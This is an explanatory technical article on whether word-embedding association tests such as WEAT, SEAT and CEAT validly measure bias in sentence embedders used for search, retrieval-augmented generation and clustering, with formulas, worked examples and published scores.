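# Do bias tests made for word vectors carry over to the sentence embeddings used in search and clustering?

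## Association tests, sentence embeddings, and what search and clustering do with them

A text embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred or a few thousand, that represents a word or passage as a point in space. Texts with related meanings get nearby points, so a program can search, sort or group texts by measuring distances. Embeddings also pick up stereotypes from a model's training text. In many embeddings, men's names lie closer to words about careers, and women's names lie closer to words about family. An association test measures this by comparing how close two sets of terms lie to two other sets.

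*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the best-known association test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), for models that give each word a single vector. Search engines, clustering tools and chatbots that look things up now commonly rely on models that turn a whole passage into one vector, and researchers have adapted the test for these models. But several conditions must hold before a score on lists of names and nouns can indicate bias in a ranked list of résumés.

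### From word vectors to embedders

A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence. Two well-known static models, word2vec and GloVe, learn their vectors from which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which does not depend on their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

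Giving each word a single vector is crude. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft of the WEAT paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted that a name that is also an ordinary word, such as Will, gets one vector for all its uses, and that phrases get no vector. For a comparison with employment statistics, they had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer".

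Later language models such as BERT and GPT-2 produce contextual representations, in which the vector for a word depends on the words around it. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, gives the example of "dog" in a sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. A static model uses the same vector in both. Across BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo, Ethayarajh found that the best possible fixed vector would capture, on average, less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors across contexts. That figure is adjusted for anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to lie in a narrow cone, which raises all cosine similarities and can complicate association scores. A bias test on these models therefore has no single vector for a name such as "Amy", and whoever designs the test must choose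 a sentence to put the name in.

Search needs a single vector for each text, called a sentence embedding. Pooling produces it by combining the vectors of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words). *Sentence-BERT* (2019) describes three ways to pool: using the output for a special token at the start of the text, averaging all the token vectors (the default), or taking the largest value in each dimension. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) also averages, over the last layer of a large language model, while Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, used the closing token's vector when testing general language models as embedders. The choice matters for bias because in an averaged passage of 200 tokens, a first name directly contributes only one or two of the vectors, though it also affects its neighbours' vectors through context.

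Pooling alone does not make a good embedder, which here means the model in a search or clustering pipeline that turns texts into sentence embeddings. A language model learns to predict words, and nothing in that task forces the cosine between two of its pooled vectors to track whether one passage answers the other. Contrastive training supplies this. The trainer shows the model a query q, a passage p that answers it, and other passages that do not, and adjusts the model to lower this loss:

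loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(cos(q, t)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every candidate text t, including the right one. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses 0.02. At that temperature, a lead of 0.06 in cosine similarity gives the right passage about twenty times the weight of a rival, while a lead of 0.006 gives it about 1.35 times. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding 0.3 to all of them leaves it unchanged.

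A model learns little from wrong answers that are easy to reject, so trainers look for hard negatives, which are wrong passages that resemble the query. They may mistakenly pick a passage that is right. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers embedders for page images, keeps only negatives whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the correct page's.

Sentence embedders are now often built from general language models. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) presents three embedders based on Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Giga-Embeddings* uses three training stages: broad contrastive training, then retrieval with hard negatives, then a mixture of retrieval, classification, clustering and similarity tasks. Stereotypes could enter such an embedder from the original language model or from the training pairs in any of those stages, and a test on the finished vectors cannot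 separate these sources.

### WEAT, step by step

WEAT is based on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people sort words faster when they associate the paired concepts. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. WEAT uses two sets of target words, X and Y, for the groups or concepts being compared, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the gender and career test, X is eight male names (such as John, Paul and Mike), Y is eight female names (such as Amy, Joan and Lisa), A is eight career words (such as "salary" and "office"), and B is eight family words (such as "home" and "wedding").

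The calculation begins with a single target word w, and measures how much closer it lies to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value for "John" means that the vector for "John" is closer on average to the career words. The test statistic adds up these associations over each target set and subtracts:

S = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

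To judge whether S is surprisingly large, a permutation test pools the sixteen names, splits them into two groups of eight in every possible way, and recomputes S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that beat the real one. If hardly any arbitrary split separates the names as well as the split by gender does, chance is a poor explanation. Last comes the effect size:

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] ÷ standard deviation of s over all the target words

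The top line, before any division, is a similarity gap: a raw difference in cosine similarity between two groups.

On GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of d = 1.81 for gender and career, with p below 0.001. Using pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, they found 1.50 for flowers against insects and 1.41 for European American against African American names. They reproduced every human association they tested. They also warned against interpreting these effect sizes in the same way as those from human studies, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people. The human experiment on gender and career had an effect size of 0.72 from some 39,000 participants, but this does not mean that GloVe is two and a half times as biased as they are.

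d keeps the gap between X and Y relative to the spread of the associations, but discards their absolute size. For example, if the two words in X have associations of 0.06 and 0.04, and the two in Y have −0.02 and 0.00, the means are 0.05 and −0.01, a gap of 0.06. The sample standard deviation of all four values is about 0.0365, so d is about 1.64. In a second model where every association is a tenth as large, the gap and the standard deviation are also a tenth as large, so d is the same.

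| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Associations in X | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.006, 0.004 |
| Associations in Y | −0.02, 0.00 | −0.002, 0.000 |
| Similarity gap | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Standard deviation | 0.037 | 0.0037 |
| Effect size d | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The gap is ten times smaller, but d is unchanged. Both models show a very large effect by the usual convention, which counts a d of 0.8 as large.

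Neither result is significant, though. Four words split into two pairs in only six ways, and in the first model those splits give S values of 0.12, 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 and −0.12. The real split gives the highest value, so p is one in six, or 0.17, counting the real split itself. With two words a side, p can't be lower than that for any set of vectors. Three words a side allow 20 splits and a minimum p of exactly 0.05, and eight allow 12,870 splits.

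Whether the software counts the real split matters a lot for small sets. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, which extends WEAT to template sentences under the name SEAT, explain that the original code fitted a normal curve to a sample of splits instead of counting them. On the four-word example, that would give a p-value of about 0.05 rather than 0.17. May, Wang and colleagues counted splits, including ties. They kept the original's sample standard deviation, which the table also uses; the population version would change 1.64 to 1.90.

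Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed the problem in its most extreme form by using one word in each set. The population standard deviation is then always half the difference between the two associations, so d is 2 or −2 however small that difference is. When they compared "dog" and "cat" on "womanly" and "manly", the difference was 0.001 and the effect size was 2.0. They could also reverse a result by changing the attribute words. "Door" came out more male than "curtain" with "masculine" and "feminine", but more female with "woman" and "man". Serious uses of WEAT have longer word lists, which reduce the weakness but don't remove it.

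Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that the WEAT score d always lies between −2 and 2, and that it reaches the extremes when the words within each target set all have the same association. The score therefore depends on how uniform the associations are within each set, as well as on how far apart the sets are. When they compared two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the selection with the cleaner separation got the lower d. A score of zero doesn't rule out bias either. If the words in X have associations of 0.05 and −0.05, and the words in Y have the same pair, d is zero although every word has a nonzero association. They conclude that WEAT can confirm a bias but cannot measure how large it is.

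Reporting the raw gap, without the division, helps with comparisons within one model. Comparisons across models remain a problem because the largest association a word can have depends on how far apart the model places the two attribute sets, as Schröder and colleagues also show. A model that places career and family words close together will produce small gaps for every word tested.

### What search and clustering do with the vectors

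Top-k retrieval is the core of vector search. The system embeds every document once and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the system embeds it, computes its cosine similarity to each document, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. Suppose k is 10, and two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name score 0.712 and 0.706 for a job description. If the tenth-best of the other résumés scores 0.709, the 0.006 gap means that only the first version is returned. If the tenth-best scores 0.650, both versions are returned, and the same gap changes the ranking by at most a few places.

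In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches the top k passages for a user's question and adds them to the input of a separate language model, which uses them to write an answer. The embedder's similarity scores determine which passages are fetched, so a relevant passage ranked below the top k cannot contribute to the answer. A fetched passage may not contribute either, since the language model can ignore it or rely on what it learned in training.

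Clustering, unlike search, has no query. K-means, a common method, starts with k provisional centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance between texts and their centres. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two texts equals 2 − 2cos, so the clusters also depend on cosine similarity. Whether they split by gender, for example, depends on how much of the distance between texts comes from gender and how much from topic, length or style. K-means does not use attribute sets, so a collection of biographies could split neatly into men's and women's clusters even if both lay equally close to career words and to family words, which would make d zero.

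Uriot argues that WEAT is a better guide to applications such as RAG and clustering than methods that first project the vectors onto a gender direction, because WEAT uses cosine similarities between the original embeddings. This is partly right, since search engines do compute cosines. But WEAT averages them over lists and then divides by the spread among the target words, which no search engine does. How far a gap in similarity moves a document in a ranking depends on how closely the rival documents are spaced, and WEAT doesn't measure that. If rivals' similarities are about 0.01 apart, a gap of 0.06 moves a document roughly six places and a gap of 0.006 often doesn't move it at all, yet both gaps came with d = 1.64 in the table. The raw gap isn't sufficient either, because shrinking all the similarities for a query by the same factor shrinks the gap but leaves the order intact.

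In the original work, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledged that distances between word vectors have no intuitive interpretation, and wrote that their results did not need one. They wanted to show that human associations are preserved in text statistics, and relative closeness is enough to show that.

### Intrinsic measures, extrinsic measures, and what has to connect them

An intrinsic measure of bias, such as WEAT, uses only the vectors. An extrinsic measure uses an application's rankings, errors or answers. As examples of bias in applications, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, give a speech recogniser that makes more errors on African American dialects and a hiring classifier that wrongly rejects more qualified women than qualified men. They write that WEAT began as an indicator that stereotypes were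 present and that researchers later used it to predict problems in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could find no earlier study confirming that it predicts them.

The assumption is not silly. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a program, which they call a straw man, that rates the mood of a text by adding up how close each word lies to pleasant and unpleasant words. Swap a European American name for an African American one in a film review, and the rating would drop. There the association feeds straight into the output. A modern search or RAG system puts a good deal more in between, and for a WEAT-style score to carry over to it, three links have to hold:

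1. **The test is valid on sentence embeddings.** The names and attributes have to go into sentences of some kind, and the score should reflect the groups and concepts, not the accident of which sentences the tester chose.
2. **The score predicts rankings or clusters.** Embedders with higher scores should also be the ones that move a résumé further when only the name changes, or that sort texts more strongly by group.
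3. **The rankings or clusters predict the final output.** A shift in what the embedder retrieves should show up in the answer that the language model writes, or in the decision that somebody bases on the list.

Evidence that a bias test is well designed for sentence embeddings does not show that its scores predict search rankings. An embedder that scores near zero, meaning little measured bias, may still rank one group's documents below the cutoff, so a language model given only the top results never receives them.

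## Words placed in template sentences: the 2019 Sentence Encoder Association Test

May and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to apply WEAT to models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. The developers of one such model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, had already tested it with the original word lists, but only on single words. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) keeps WEAT's formulas but replaces each set of words, such as names, with a set of short sentences containing them, and uses sentence vectors instead of word vectors. WEAT is the special case in which every sentence is one word long.

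### From a word to a set of sentences

The sentences come from templates such as "This is ___." and "___ is here." The templates rely on pointing words like "this", "that" and "there". May and colleagues call them "semantically bleached" because they carry little meaning beyond the inserted word. They are meant to capture what the encoder associates with a name itself, and to keep out the contexts in which the name usually occurs in the training text.

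Each name goes into eight templates, so "Adam" produces "This is Adam.", "Adam is there.", "The person's name is Adam." and five more. Eight male names become 64 sentences. The number of templates for an attribute word depends on its grammar. The noun "caress" fits fourteen, singular and plural, while the adjective "shrill" fits three. SEAT averages over sentences, so in a set that mixes the two, a noun can have nearly five times the weight of an adjective.

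A template sentence can also hold a phrase such as "African American", whereas WEAT has to represent African Americans by first names because no common single word names the group. May and colleagues built alternative versions of several tests, replacing names with group terms or the reverse, and found significant associations more often in the versions that used names.

One family of tests also uses unbleached templates, in which the context is part of the stereotype. An example is "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills."

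The seven encoders they tested each need some way to get from a sentence to a single vector:

| Encoder | How it produces one vector | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | Mean of the static vectors of the words | 300 |
| InferSent | Largest value in each dimension, from a recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 4,096 |
| GenSen | Final state of recurrent networks trained on several tasks, including translation | 4,096 |
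| Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) | Mean of vectors for words and word pairs, passed through a further network | 512 |
| ELMo | Mean over the words, then a sum over the layers | 1,024 |
| GPT | Top-layer vector at the last word | 768 |
| BERT (large) | Top-layer vector at a special token placed before the first word | 1,024 |

These choices change how much the template influences the vector. GPT's vector is taken at the last word, which is the name in "This is Katie." but "here" in "Katie is here." The second vector still depends on "Katie" through context, but the test treats the two as equally good samples of the same concept.

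### The scores

Positive numbers in the table below mean the association is in the stereotypical direction. A dagger marks results that stayed significant at the 0.01 level after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Sentence-level test | GloVe average | InferSent | GenSen | USE | ELMo (faulty code) | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.56† | 1.65† | 1.22† | 1.38† | 0.42† | 0.81† | 0.62† |
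| European/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.52† | 1.07† | 0.97† | 0.32 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.74† | 1.69† | 1.63† | 0.83† | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Angry black woman stereotype | 0.62† | 0.98† | 1.05† | −0.19 | 0.52 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Competence (double bind), bleached | 0.79† | 0.57 | 0.83† | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Competence (double bind), unbleached | 0.84 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
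| Likability (double bind), bleached | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| Likability (double bind), unbleached | 0.51 | 1.33 | 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.90 | −0.87 | 0.99 |

The angry black woman stereotype portrays black women as loud, hostile and domineering. The test compares how strongly white-identifying and black-identifying women's names, such as Emily and Lakisha, are associated with adjectives like "shrill" and "argumentative" and with their opposites. Separate tests for race and gender could both miss this stereotype because it is specific to black women. The GloVe average, InferSent and GenSen all reproduced it.

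The double bind comes from a social psychology experiment in which people judged women who had clearly succeeded in a stereotypically male job less likable than equally successful men, and judged women whose success was uncertain less competent. May and colleagues turned this into two tests. The likability test described people as engineers with "superior technical skills", and the competence test called them only engineers. As controls, they ran "bleached" versions that mentioned no job. After the correction, the only evidence left was in the competence controls, where the GloVe average and GenSen still associated women's names with incompetence.

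Set sizes probably explain part of that. An unbleached test has one template and so eight sentences a side, which makes the smallest possible p-value one in 12,870, or about 0.00008. The correction covered every combination of model and test, so the threshold was very strict. No published comparison with eight items a side passed it, not even the single-word gender and career test on GenSen, which had an effect size of 1.84. The bleached versions have 64 sentences a side, and the GloVe average passed on one of them with an effect size of only 0.79. BERT's effect size of 1.17 for engineers and competence was significant before the correction, so it deserves attention even though it did not pass afterward. In the bleached version, BERT's effect size was 0.39.

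The bleached tests have the opposite weakness, because their p-values are too small if the question is about women's names in general. The permutation test shuffles sentences, so it treats "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." as two independent pieces of evidence about women, although both depend on the same name. One unusual name is therefore counted eight times.

ELMo, GPT and BERT, all from 2018, have mostly small or negative scores in the table. May and colleagues note that "at face value" these results suggest newer encoders are less biased, but they caution against taking either the number of significant results or the average effect size as an absolute measure of bias.

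Another reason for caution about the ELMo column is an error in the original code, which Husse and Spitz (2022) reported in *Mind Your Bias*. ELMo's embedding function takes a list of words, but the code passed it the sentence as one string, so it produced vectors for single characters. With the error fixed, ELMo's effect size rose from 0.42 to 1.18 for flowers and insects, from −0.38 to 0.37 for European and African American names, and from −0.38 to 1.38 for gender and career. The last figure is not far below the older encoders' scores.

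BERT's scores were fragile too. Husse and Spitz used a smaller BERT and a cleaned-up set of templates, and got 1.05 for gender and career, compared with the −0.34 they list as the original score. They describe their BERT results as "slightly diverging" from the original ones, which understates this difference. Of two later general language models in the same study, OPT scored 1.29 on that test and BLOOM 0.09. These scores don't support a steady decline in bias from one generation of models to the next.

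### Pairs of tests that should have agreed

May and colleagues did not know about the coding error, but they distrusted their results for other reasons. Two of the original WEAT tests measure nearly the same stereotype. One asks whether mathematics is closer to male terms and the arts to female terms, and the other replaces mathematics with science. The sets are the same size, so the p-values should be similar. For the GloVe average they are. For three other encoders they are far apart:

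| Encoder (sentence version) | p, mathematics/arts | p, science/arts |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| BERT | 0.00001 | 0.14 |
| GenSen | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| GPT | 0.89 | 0.0001 |

Differences between p-values can look more dramatic than they are. A rough check is to convert each p-value to a standard score, the number of standard deviations from the result expected by chance. The difference between two independent standard scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4. GenSen's scores are 1.2 and 3.1, and a difference of 1.9 is unremarkable, so the anomaly is doubtful for GenSen. BERT's scores differ by at least 3.2, which makes the anomaly likely. GPT's scores are −1.2 and 3.7, and the anomaly is real there because a difference of 4.9 is very hard to attribute to luck.

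The second anomaly concerned ELMo. Three WEAT tests compare European American and African American names on pleasantness, each using fewer words than the last. Smaller sets give a test less power, so the p-values should rise. They did for the GloVe average, from 0.00001 in the two larger tests to 0.01 in the smallest, but ELMo's fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. May and colleagues took this to mean that ELMo gives very different vectors to words with similar meanings. That conclusion is unreliable because the code was feeding ELMo separate characters. Husse and Spitz reran only the largest of the three tests, so it is unknown whether the pattern remains after the correction.

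The inference May and colleagues drew from the anomalies doesn't depend on ELMo alone. An association test assumes that the items in a set are interchangeable examples of one concept, as "Katie" and "Emily" would be of something like "white American woman". If swapping mathematics for science changes the result completely, the encoder's vectors probably don't group the items that way. A significant score would then hold for the sentences tested, but other names or wordings might not give the same result.

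They offer two explanations, one of which is that the templates carry more meaning than they appear to. This can distort the score even when every name appears in every template. Suppose two sentences with a man's name each have an association of 0.01, and two with a woman's name each have −0.01. The gap between the averages is 0.02 and the effect size is 1.73. Now suppose one template raises every association by 0.02 and the other lowers it by 0.02, whoever the sentence is about. The man's sentences move to 0.03 and −0.01, and the woman's to 0.01 and −0.03. The gap is still 0.02, but the spread has more than doubled, so the effect size drops to 0.77. Here the templates only lower the score, but a template that shifts some names more than others can also create or reverse a gap. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) gives this explanation some support, reporting very weak and sometimes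 negative correlations between the scores from different bleached templates.

The other explanation is that cosine similarity is a poor measure of closeness for these encoders. This would also account for the results of the single-word tests, which use no template. *Sentence-BERT*, published a few months later, provides evidence for it. The paper compares cosines with human ratings of sentence similarity and reports their rank correlation, with 100 as perfect agreement. BERT's start-token vector, the kind SEAT used, scored only 29, compared with 55 for averaged BERT token vectors, 61 for averaged GloVe vectors, 65 for InferSent and 71 for USE.

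The encoder whose cosines reflect meaning least well is also among those with the lowest bias scores. The flowers and insects test serves as a control, because any model that has learned ordinary English should place flowers closer to pleasant words, and nobody expects newer models to have lost that association. BERT scored 0.62 on it, against 1.56 for the GloVe average, and in the single-word version only 0.22 against 1.50. A test that barely detects this association could easily miss a gender stereotype. Poor cosines don't explain every low score, though. USE does well against the human ratings and on flowers, yet it scored only 0.32 on the race test and −0.19 on the angry black woman stereotype.

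The result also depends on which vector the tester takes from the sentence. Husse and Spitz ran a test that compares white men's names with black women's names on stereotyped traits. With BERT's start-token vector, the effect size was −0.53, a moderate association in the opposite direction to the stereotype. With the vectors at the names themselves, in the same kind of template sentence, it was 1.49, a strong association in line with the stereotype.

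### A null result is not a clean result

May and colleagues conclude that SEAT can detect bias but can't show its absence. They argue that developers trained the models on naturally occurring text without explicitly controlling for bias, so it would be surprising if the models had picked up none of the stereotypes in that text. They also argue that a score near zero can mean the association is absent, but it can also mean that noise from the templates hid it, that the chosen names didn't form a coherent group, that the cosines carried little information, or that the bias appears only in contexts the templates leave out, as BERT's scores for engineers suggest.

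Schröder and colleagues criticize the effect size but allow that large differences in it probably reflect real differences in bias. That is reasonable when both effect sizes come from the same kind of vector. It doesn't justify comparing 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors with 0.08 for BERT's start token, because the cosines differ so much in quality.

Researchers later used SEAT in the way that the warning advised against. *FairFil* (2021), which presents a method for debiasing text encoders, reports the absolute effect size as its measure of bias, so zero is the best possible result. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) uses SEAT as one of its three benchmarks based on the model alone. A debiasing method can lower the score by removing a stereotype, but it can also do so by scrambling the vectors until the names no longer form a group. *FairFil* also checks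 that the altered embeddings still work in other tasks, which would catch heavy scrambling but perhaps not mild scrambling.

### From BERT's start token to contrastive embedders

None of the seven encoders is a modern search embedder. BERT learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another, whereas the contrastive training used for search embedders directly adjusts the cosines between texts. The underlying networks have changed less than the training. Most of the 24 embedding models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) start from a BERT-like encoder, which their developers train contrastively on large amounts of loosely paired text and then on labelled data.

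In *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT models and took the vector at a special token that closes the text, which is close to how SEAT handled GPT. They trained that vector so that neighbouring passages from the internet would have high cosine similarity, and the resulting embedders outperformed earlier unsupervised ones at search. Using a single token's vector is therefore not a problem in itself, and the low scores for GPT and BERT in 2019 are poor evidence about embedders built from similar networks. Contrastive training could reveal associations that cosine similarity did not show before, or it could weaken them.

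The objection to cosine is much weaker for such models. Contrastive training makes cosines informative about the relation between the training pairs, but that relation may not be the one a bias test is meant to measure. The embedders from Neelakantan and colleagues were strong at search, yet the largest scored 71 on sentence similarity benchmarks, where the best earlier unsupervised model had scored 80. They suspect that the benchmarks use a different definition of similarity, and ask whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" should count as similar. It is even less clear what the cosine between "This is Katie." and "This is a salary." should be, and an embedder's training data probably included few pairs like that. *ML-EAT* (2024), a method for breaking an association test into its parts, still identifies cases where cosine similarity is ineffective and the test is unreliable.

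Contrastive training also doesn't reduce the meaning that the templates add. An embedder for search has to distinguish "Katie is here." from "The person's name is Katie.", since the two answer different questions, and separating them well increases the spread in the denominator of the effect size. Whether the "mathematics" and "science" tests now give matching results is an open question for each new embedder, but anyone running SEAT on a current model can easily run both, along with the flowers and insects test, before interpreting the gender score.

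The warning about null results applies especially to embedders with a narrow purpose. *Unified Work Embeddings* (De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte, 2025) describes a model trained contrastively to match job titles with skills. The standard gender and career test uses words like "wedding" and "cousin", which have little to do with that task. A score near zero would not show whether the model places male terms closer to engineering job titles, an association that could matter more for its rankings.

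## Words sampled from real sentences: the Contextualized Embedding Association Test

SEAT compares vectors for whole template sentences, so the rest of the sentence can affect the score. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but compared vectors for individual words. For "This is Shanice.", they used the vector at "Shanice" instead of the sentence vector. The other words still influence that vector, because the model computes it in context, but their own vectors are not compared.

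### Word vectors against sentence vectors

Tan and Celis ran most tests in three ways: on the word alone, on the sentence vector, and on the word's vector inside the sentence. They count each version separately in their total of 92 tests. The table shows how many tests gave an association in the stereotypical direction that was significant at the 0.01 level.

| Kind of bias (number of tests) | GloVe average | ELMo (faulty code) | BERT base | BERT large | GPT | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
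|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (34) | 73% | 3% | 32% | 12% | 35% | 24% | 15% |
| Race (31) | 60% | 10% | 58% | 58% | 39% | 42% | 42% |
| Race and gender combined (21) | 29% | 10% | 71% | 38% | 33% | 29% | 10% |
| Disability and age (6) | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| All (92) | 58% | 8% | 48% | 33% | 35% | 32% | 23% |

The GloVe column covers only 60 tests because a static vector is the same in every sentence. The ELMo column is affected by the coding error in the original SEAT software. With the error fixed, and using the vectors at the words, Husse and Spitz got 1.41 instead of −0.10 for gender and career.

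Across the six contextual models, Tan and Celis found 93 cases where the sentence vector or the contextual word vector gave a significant result. Both did in 35 cases, only the word vector in 34, and only the sentence vector in 24. So in more than 60% of these cases, the finding depended on which vector they used. For BERT base, the gender and career score was −0.74 with sentence vectors and 0.67 with word vectors. For BERT large, sentence vectors gave the higher score on a test of white men's and Black women's names with pleasant and unpleasant words, 1.68 compared with 0.26 for word vectors.

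Tan and Celis argue that sentence vectors mix in effects that hide bias, and they recommend using both sentence vectors and contextual word vectors. The 24 cases of bias that only the sentence vector revealed are hard to reconcile with the idea that it mainly hides bias. Templates also give some models very little context. GPT and GPT-2 compute each word's vector from only that word and the words before it. Three of the eight name templates begin with the name, so the name gets the same vector in all three.

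### From templates to Reddit comments

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped the templates. They reasoned that a few fixed sentences show only a small part of how a model represents a word. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) works as follows:

1. Find sentences containing each WEAT word in 500 million Reddit comments from 2014.
2. Run the sentences through the language model and keep the vector at the word. Husse and Spitz report that the context is short, with four words on either side.
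3. Draw one of these vectors at random for each word in the target and attribute sets.
4. Compute the effect size d, exactly as in WEAT.
5. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and combine the results.

Trying every combination of sentences is impractical, because even five words in each of the four sets and two sentences per word give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

Unlike in templates, "Mike" and "Lisa" now come from different comments. If Reddit users mention Mike mostly when discussing sport and Lisa mostly when discussing relationships, the names' vectors will reflect those topics. The score then mixes what the model associates with the names and what people happened to write around them, and the test can't separate the two. Guo and Caliskan wanted a natural range of contexts, and they acknowledge that the corpus carries its users' biases.

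### Combining 10,000 effect sizes

To combine the draws, Guo and Caliskan use a random-effects model, a method from meta-analysis for pooling studies whose true effects may differ. The combined effect size is a weighted average:

combined d = Σ vᵢdᵢ ÷ Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 ÷ (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the variance within draw i, which they define as the square of the standard deviation in the denominator of d. σ² is the variance between draws. With wᵢ = 1 ÷ Vᵢ and N draws, they estimate it in two steps:

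Q = Σ wᵢdᵢ² − (Σ wᵢdᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ

σ² = [Q − (N − 1)] ÷ [Σ wᵢ − Σ wᵢ² ÷ Σ wᵢ], or zero if this is negative

Here is an invented example with three draws:

| Draw | d | Standard deviation of associations | V | w | Final weight v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 400 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 100 | 3.19 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 400 | 3.27 |

Q is 164 and σ² is about 0.304, which gives a combined d of 0.501, compared with a plain average of 0.5. The weighting hardly matters because V is measured in squared cosines, which are tiny, while σ² is measured in squared effect sizes. An ordinary meta-analysis would use the sampling variance of d, which is at least 0.25 for two groups of eight. Under CEAT's definition, the combined score is close to a plain average whenever d varies much from draw to draw.

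The size of the combined score is much more informative than its p-value, because with enough draws even a tiny score can be significant. In the example, the standard error, √(1 ÷ Σ vᵢ), is 0.32 and p is about 0.12. With 10,000 draws and the same spread, the standard error would fall to 0.0056, and a combined d of 0.02 would have a p-value of about 0.0003. In the published results, GPT scored 0.01 on one of the race tests with 10,000 draws, which was significant at the 0.01 level. With 1,000 draws, it scored 0.00 and p was 0.70.

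Repeated draws make CEAT's result depend less on which sentences are picked, but they can't make up for a poor choice of words, since every draw uses the same names. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) shows how easily small word lists can mislead. WEAT averages similarities before comparing groups, which, according to the paper, discards information about sample size. In simulations with no real difference between the groups, about 38% of runs gave an effect size at least as extreme as one that had looked large.

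### Scores by model and by context

The table gives selected combined effect sizes from 10,000 random draws. The last row compares Mexican American women's names with European American men's names, using traits that people had listed as stereotypes of each group.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
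| European/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mathematics/arts, male/female terms | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Science/arts, male/female terms | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Mexican American women/European American men, stereotyped traits | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.16 | −0.32 |

Guo and Caliskan conclude that ELMo is the most biased of the four models, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. They also found stronger bias against groups defined by both race and gender than against groups defined by race alone. But that comparison changes the attribute words as well as the groups. Traits chosen as stereotypes of a particular group may give a higher score than general words like "pleasure" and "filth" even if the underlying bias is no stronger.

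The effect size also varied between draws, most for GPT-2 and least for ELMo. For the test in the last row, ELMo's results cluster in a few neighbouring values, while GPT-2's are spread much more widely, so its histogram is only about a third as tall. A single draw from GPT-2 can therefore be far from its average. Guo and Caliskan make the same point about Tan and Celis's scores, which they regard as individual samples from a wide distribution.

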